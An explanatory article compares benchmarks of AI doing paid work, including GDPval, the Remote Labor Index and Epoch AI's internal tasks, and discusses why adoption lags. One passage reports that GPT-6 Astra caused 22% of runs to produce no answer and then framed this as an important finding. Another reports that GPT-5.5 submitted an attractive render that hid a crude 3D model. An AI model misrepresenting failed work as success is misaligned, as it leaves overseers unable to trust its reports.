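OpenAI's *GDPval* (Patwardhan, Dias and colleagues, 2025) is the best-known attempt to measure how well AI does paid work. It covers 44 occupations that have high total earnings and consist mostly of computer work, drawn from the nine sectors that each contribute more than 5% of American GDP. Professionals with an average of 14 years' experience wrote 1,320 tasks based on their own jobs. The average task takes an expert seven hours. In one task, described in Transformer's *AI models are getting really good at things you do at work*, the model plays a police firearms training coordinator and writes a report for the chief about buying new rifles.

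For 220 of these tasks, other experts compare the model's work with a professional's without knowing which is which. A model's score is the share of comparisons in which the experts think its work is at least as good. The best model in the original study, Claude Opus 4.1, scored 47.6%. *GDPVAL* (Arora, 2025) reports that GPT-5.2 had reached 70.9% by December 2025.

GPT-5.2's 70.9% score on GDPval is for tasks from 44 occupations, which together earn about $3 trillion a year, or roughly a quarter of American wages. If the model could do 70.9% of the work in those occupations and none in any other, it could do about 18% of paid work, measured by wages. Even that estimate assumes the tasks represent the whole of each job, but GDPval leaves out physical work, conversations with colleagues and clients, and anything that needs a company's private software.

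*Remote Labor Index* (Mazeika, Gatti and colleagues, 2025) tests AI systems on 240 complete freelance projects, mostly past work bought from freelancers on Upwork. The projects include architecture, product design, animation and computer games. The average project took a person 28.9 hours and cost $633, though half cost $200 or less. Three evaluators compare the AI's result with the freelancer's and decide whether a reasonable client would accept the AI's work.

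When the index came out in October 2025, the best AI agent passed on 2.5% of projects. About 46% of the results were poor work and 36% were incomplete, including videos that lasted eight seconds instead of eight minutes. By mid-2026 Claude Fable 5 had reached 15.8%, according to the Center for AI Safety's *A Significant Increase in Digital Labor Automation*. Some of that gain came from better software around the models. For example, a second agent now criticises each result, and the first agent revises it.

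### Why the same model scores 71% and 2.5%

GPT-5.2 scored 70.9% on GDPval but only 2.5% on the Remote Labor Index. The main reason is probably that the two benchmarks contain different kinds of work. GDPval consists largely of documents, spreadsheets and slides, whereas many of the freelance projects in the Remote Labor Index require the model to operate design software and judge how something looks, sounds or moves. In one project, the client wants a 3D model of an engagement ring with a different stone. Fable 5's ring looked much better than earlier attempts, but the prongs that hold the stone were still crude.

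The standards for passing also differ. An expert who prefers the AI's report to a colleague's may still want to correct it before sending it. A freelance client needs a finished product, so one corrupted file can spoil an otherwise good project. Mazeika and colleagues think GDPval shows how much AI could help workers, but not whether it could complete their projects alone.

The length of the projects doesn't seem to explain the gap. The Center for AI Safety found that models do no worse on projects that take people longer. Models can finish in minutes some digital art that would take a person hours, but they fail at transcribing music, which a skilled musician can do quickly. METR bases its time horizons on the assumption that longer tasks are harder for AI. That assumption works reasonably well for software but not for this wider range of jobs.

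Neither test has perfect grading. GDPval's experts agreed with each other only 71% of the time. The Remote Labor Index's evaluators agreed 94.4% of the time, but this is weak evidence of reliable grading because almost all the projects failed. Two people who each accepted a random 3% of projects would also agree about 94% of the time.

### Epoch AI's test on its own work

Epoch AI gave six models 11 tasks from its own work, including graphic design, research planning and the study of data centres. Each model got its own Google account and roughly the information a new employee would get, and had one attempt at each task with no human help (Mantell and Stewart, 2026, in *The Epoch Brief*).

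In October 2026 the two leading models, Claude Fable 5.1 and GPT-6 Astra, each met 65% of the requirements on average. *We tried to automate Epoch* (Hong, Burnham and Bye, 2026) still counts this as failure, because Epoch would have rejected or revised every result if an employee had submitted it. In one experiment, GPT-6 Astra set the limit on answer length so low that 22% of the runs produced no answer, then presented this as an important finding about the models it was testing.

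The results from November were similar in that Hong found none of the six models met Epoch's standard for employees on any task, though two Claude models reached a contractor's level at analysing a data centre. The test is harder than a random sample of Epoch's work, because Epoch removed a simple chart-making task that Fable 5.1 could usually do in one try. Epoch now partly automates that step in its daily work.

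GPT-6.2 Astra averaged 65% on Epoch's tasks in November, 17 points below Fable 5.2, although the two are roughly level on the Epoch Capabilities Index. Since October, OpenAI's best model had gained about five points on the index, but its average on the tasks was still 65%. Anthropic's Fable had gained eight points on the index and 17 on the tasks. If Epoch graded both rounds the same way, a higher index score went with better work for Anthropic but not for OpenAI.

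With only 11 tasks, the 17 points are a rough estimate. If one task went from zero to full marks, an equally weighted average would change by nine points. The index can also hide large differences between benchmarks. Lee reports in *GPT-6 Astra leads on math benchmarks, but not on software engineering* that GPT-6 Astra initially led Fable 5.1 by 166 to 164 on the general index and trailed 164 to 167 on software engineering. The index is useful for following AI progress over the years, but an employer choosing between two leading models would learn more by trying both on a few of the company's own tasks.

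### Other tests of realistic work

Several newer tests try to reproduce the disorder of office work. In AA-Briefcase, models work on projects that would take weeks, using thousands of emails, chat messages and meeting transcripts. The Decoder's *New benchmark exposes how badly AI struggles with real knowledge work* reports that the best model, Fable 5, met every requirement on only 3% of the tasks. ORGWorld simulates nine-hour workdays with changing duties and organisational rules to follow. Fable 5.2 completed 69.6% of these days, while 13 of the 18 models completed fewer than 20%, according to EconoTimes' *ORGWorld Benchmark Finds AI Agents Struggle in Simulated Workdays* (2026).

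| Test | Work | Pass mark | Best score |
|---|---|---|---|
| GDPval | Office tasks from 44 occupations | Experts find it at least as good as a professional's | 70.9% (GPT-5.2) |
| ORGWorld | Simulated workdays | The model completes the day's work | 69.6% (Fable 5.2) |
| Remote Labor Index | Whole freelance projects | A reasonable client would accept it | 15.8% (Fable 5) |
| AA-Briefcase | Long projects with messy files | It meets every requirement | 3% (Fable 5) |
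| Epoch AI's own work | Research, design and data tasks | It meets the standard for employees | None of the tasks |

Much of this variation comes from how strict the pass mark is. As with the 20-step task described earlier, a model can usually meet any one requirement but rarely meet all of them in the same attempt.

How much paid work AI systems can do also depends on how difficult the work is. Agents' Last Exam has more than 1,500 tasks from 55 occupations, and The College Fix's *Far from human level* reports that every leading agent scored zero on the hardest group of tasks. For its own test, the research firm SemiAnalysis chose 11 fields where very capable AI would be most valuable, such as chip design and finance. *GDPx* (Kan, Megalaa and Patel, 2026) reports that the best model scored 12% when the test came out in November 2026.

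None of these tests samples the whole economy, so nobody has yet measured coverage as defined earlier. But the results suggest that the best models can produce a usable version of most short office documents, complete a minority of larger projects, and replace very few whole jobs.

### Why use lags behind ability

People have been slower to replace workers with AI than the higher scores suggest. Auyon Siddiq and Niuniu Zhang of UCLA studied 49,610 freelancers on Upwork from January 2021 to March 2026. In the types of work most exposed to language models, demand fell by only about 7% after ChatGPT came out, as SmarterArticles' *Your Expertise Is Now a Commodity* (2026) reports. Education, work history and ratings also became worse predictors of which freelancers got hired, while hourly rate became a better one. AI also creates some work for freelancers. OpenAI's *Work at the Frontier*, a study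 with Upwork, found that AI-related projects had larger budgets and took more hours.

Many people give AI part of a job and do the rest themselves. Biologists, for instance, use language models to read the literature, write and code, according to Bogaart, Mantell and Stewart (2026) in *The Epoch Brief*. This may save them a lot of time, but they still run the experiments.

One reason for the lag is that someone has to check the results. Suppose a task takes an expert seven hours, and checking an AI's version takes one. If the AI's version fails, the expert does the task from scratch. When the AI succeeds half the time, the expert spends an average of 4.5 hours per task. When the AI succeeds 10% of the time, the average is 7.3 hours, which is longer than doing the task without it. The AI has to succeed more than one time in seven to save any time.

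It would help if AI could do the checking, but so far it accepts too much bad work. The Center for AI Safety built an automated judge that was accurate for older models, but when tested on newer ones, it accepted 17.9% of GPT-5.5's projects, while human evaluators accepted 6.3%. In one project, GPT-5.5 used an image generator to make an attractive picture of a bathroom, but its actual 3D model was crude and had no textures. To notice this, a judge has to open the 3D model in the design software, which AI agents still do badly.

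Employers also usually have to pay for mistakes that slip through. If AI saves a law firm $500 on each contract, but one contract in a hundred contains an extra mistake that costs the firm $100,000, the firm has an average net loss of $500 per contract. So a company may reasonably refuse to use a system that does better than its staff on average.

The best models can also be expensive. The Center for AI Safety allowed Fable 5 to spend up to $150 on each freelance project. If it had spent the full amount every time, each acceptable result would have cost about $950, compared with an average of $633 for a freelancer. It usually spent less, but it would have needed to average under $100 per project to be cheaper than a freelancer. O'Shei (2026) reports in *Fable 5.2 tops the benchmark but runs at batch speed* that Fable 5.2 took an average of 45 minutes and $26.54 per task in one set of tests.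 Kan, Megalaa and colleagues (2026) say in *Evaluating Recent Model Releases on GDPx* that its price is already too high for many tasks. Prices for a given level of ability tend to fall, so cost may not be an obstacle for long.

Companies also have to fit AI into the way they work. GDPval gives the model everything it needs in one message, but a new employee has to find out which files are current and whom to ask. Models did worse when Patwardhan and colleagues removed some of the context from the message. Employees also improve as they learn a company's habits, but Epoch AI's *The Epoch Brief* (2026) reports little evidence that models learn from experience when they play the same complex board game repeatedly. Until they do, someone will have to keep telling them things that an employee would remember.

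### How the remaining human work limits the gains

In *Fable 5.2 and Jagged AGI*, Mollick (2026) thinks current models are almost as good as most experts at most intellectual tasks on a computer. He calls this "Jagged AGI" because the models are still much worse than people at some parts of those tasks. But he points out that in most jobs, computer work is only one task among many. If a nurse spends a quarter of her time on records and AI takes over all of it, she can care for at most a third more patients.

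In general, if AI takes over a share a of a job's time, and checking its work takes a fraction c of the time that doing the work used to take, output per worker rises by a factor of

$$\frac{1}{1-a+ca}$$

If nobody has to check anything, this gives the limits mentioned earlier, such as a tenfold rise when AI takes over 90% of the time. The table compares them with a case in which checking takes a tenth as long as doing the work:

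| Share of time AI takes over | No checking | With checking |
|---|---|---|
| 50% | 2 times | 1.8 times |
| 90% | 10 times | 5.3 times |
| 99% | 100 times | 9.2 times |
| 100% | No limit from human time | 10 times |

If people have to check the AI's work, output rises only tenfold even when AI can do every task. A company might therefore gain more from AI it can trust without checking than from AI that can do a few more tasks. These figures are upper limits, because an accountant who can prepare ten times as many tax returns still needs ten times as many clients.

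### Whether coverage grows evenly

AI is improving at many kinds of text work at once. In *Crashing Waves vs. Rising Tides*, Mertens, Kuzee and colleagues (2026) had experienced workers rate 41 models' answers to more than 6,000 tasks from the US government's database of occupations. The workers thought a manager would accept 60% of the answers without changes, and they rated 27% as better than an average worker's. Success ranged from 49.8% in legal work to 69.0% in installation and repair, where the test covered only text tasks, not physical repairs.

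Mertens and colleagues contrast "crashing waves", in which AI suddenly masters a narrow group of tasks, with "rising tides", in which it gradually gets better at nearly everything. Their results look like a rising tide. Models are only about 7 percentage points less likely to succeed at a task that takes people ten times as long, and newer models improved by similar amounts on short and long tasks. On tasks that take people about an hour and a half, the success rate of leading models rose from roughly 60% in the spring of 2024 to over 70% by the autumn of 2025. If the trend continues, they will succeed at 88–97% of these tasks by 2030.

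Progress looks much more uneven outside text-based tasks. The first successes on the Remote Labor Index were mostly in audio editing, image generation, report writing and data visualisation, while architecture and game development lagged. At Epoch, models did better at coding and data analysis than at designing experiments.

This pattern is hard to explain if every field needs its own separately built module. AI companies have an obvious commercial reason to train models for legal work, yet legal work had the lowest success rate in the MIT study, and repair staff's paperwork had the highest. The legal tasks may have been harder, or lawyers may have judged the results more strictly. Still, models seem to have a broad ability with text that carries over to jobs their developers probably never considered. That ability need not be a single capacity for all thinking, because the researchers selected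 tasks that language models could help with, and all of them involve reading and writing.

The failures suggest that some missing abilities affect many fields at once. Mazeika and colleagues found that agents often couldn't check and correct their own work, especially when checking required looking at a building from several angles or playing a game. An agent that became good at this could quickly improve at architecture, game development and web design.
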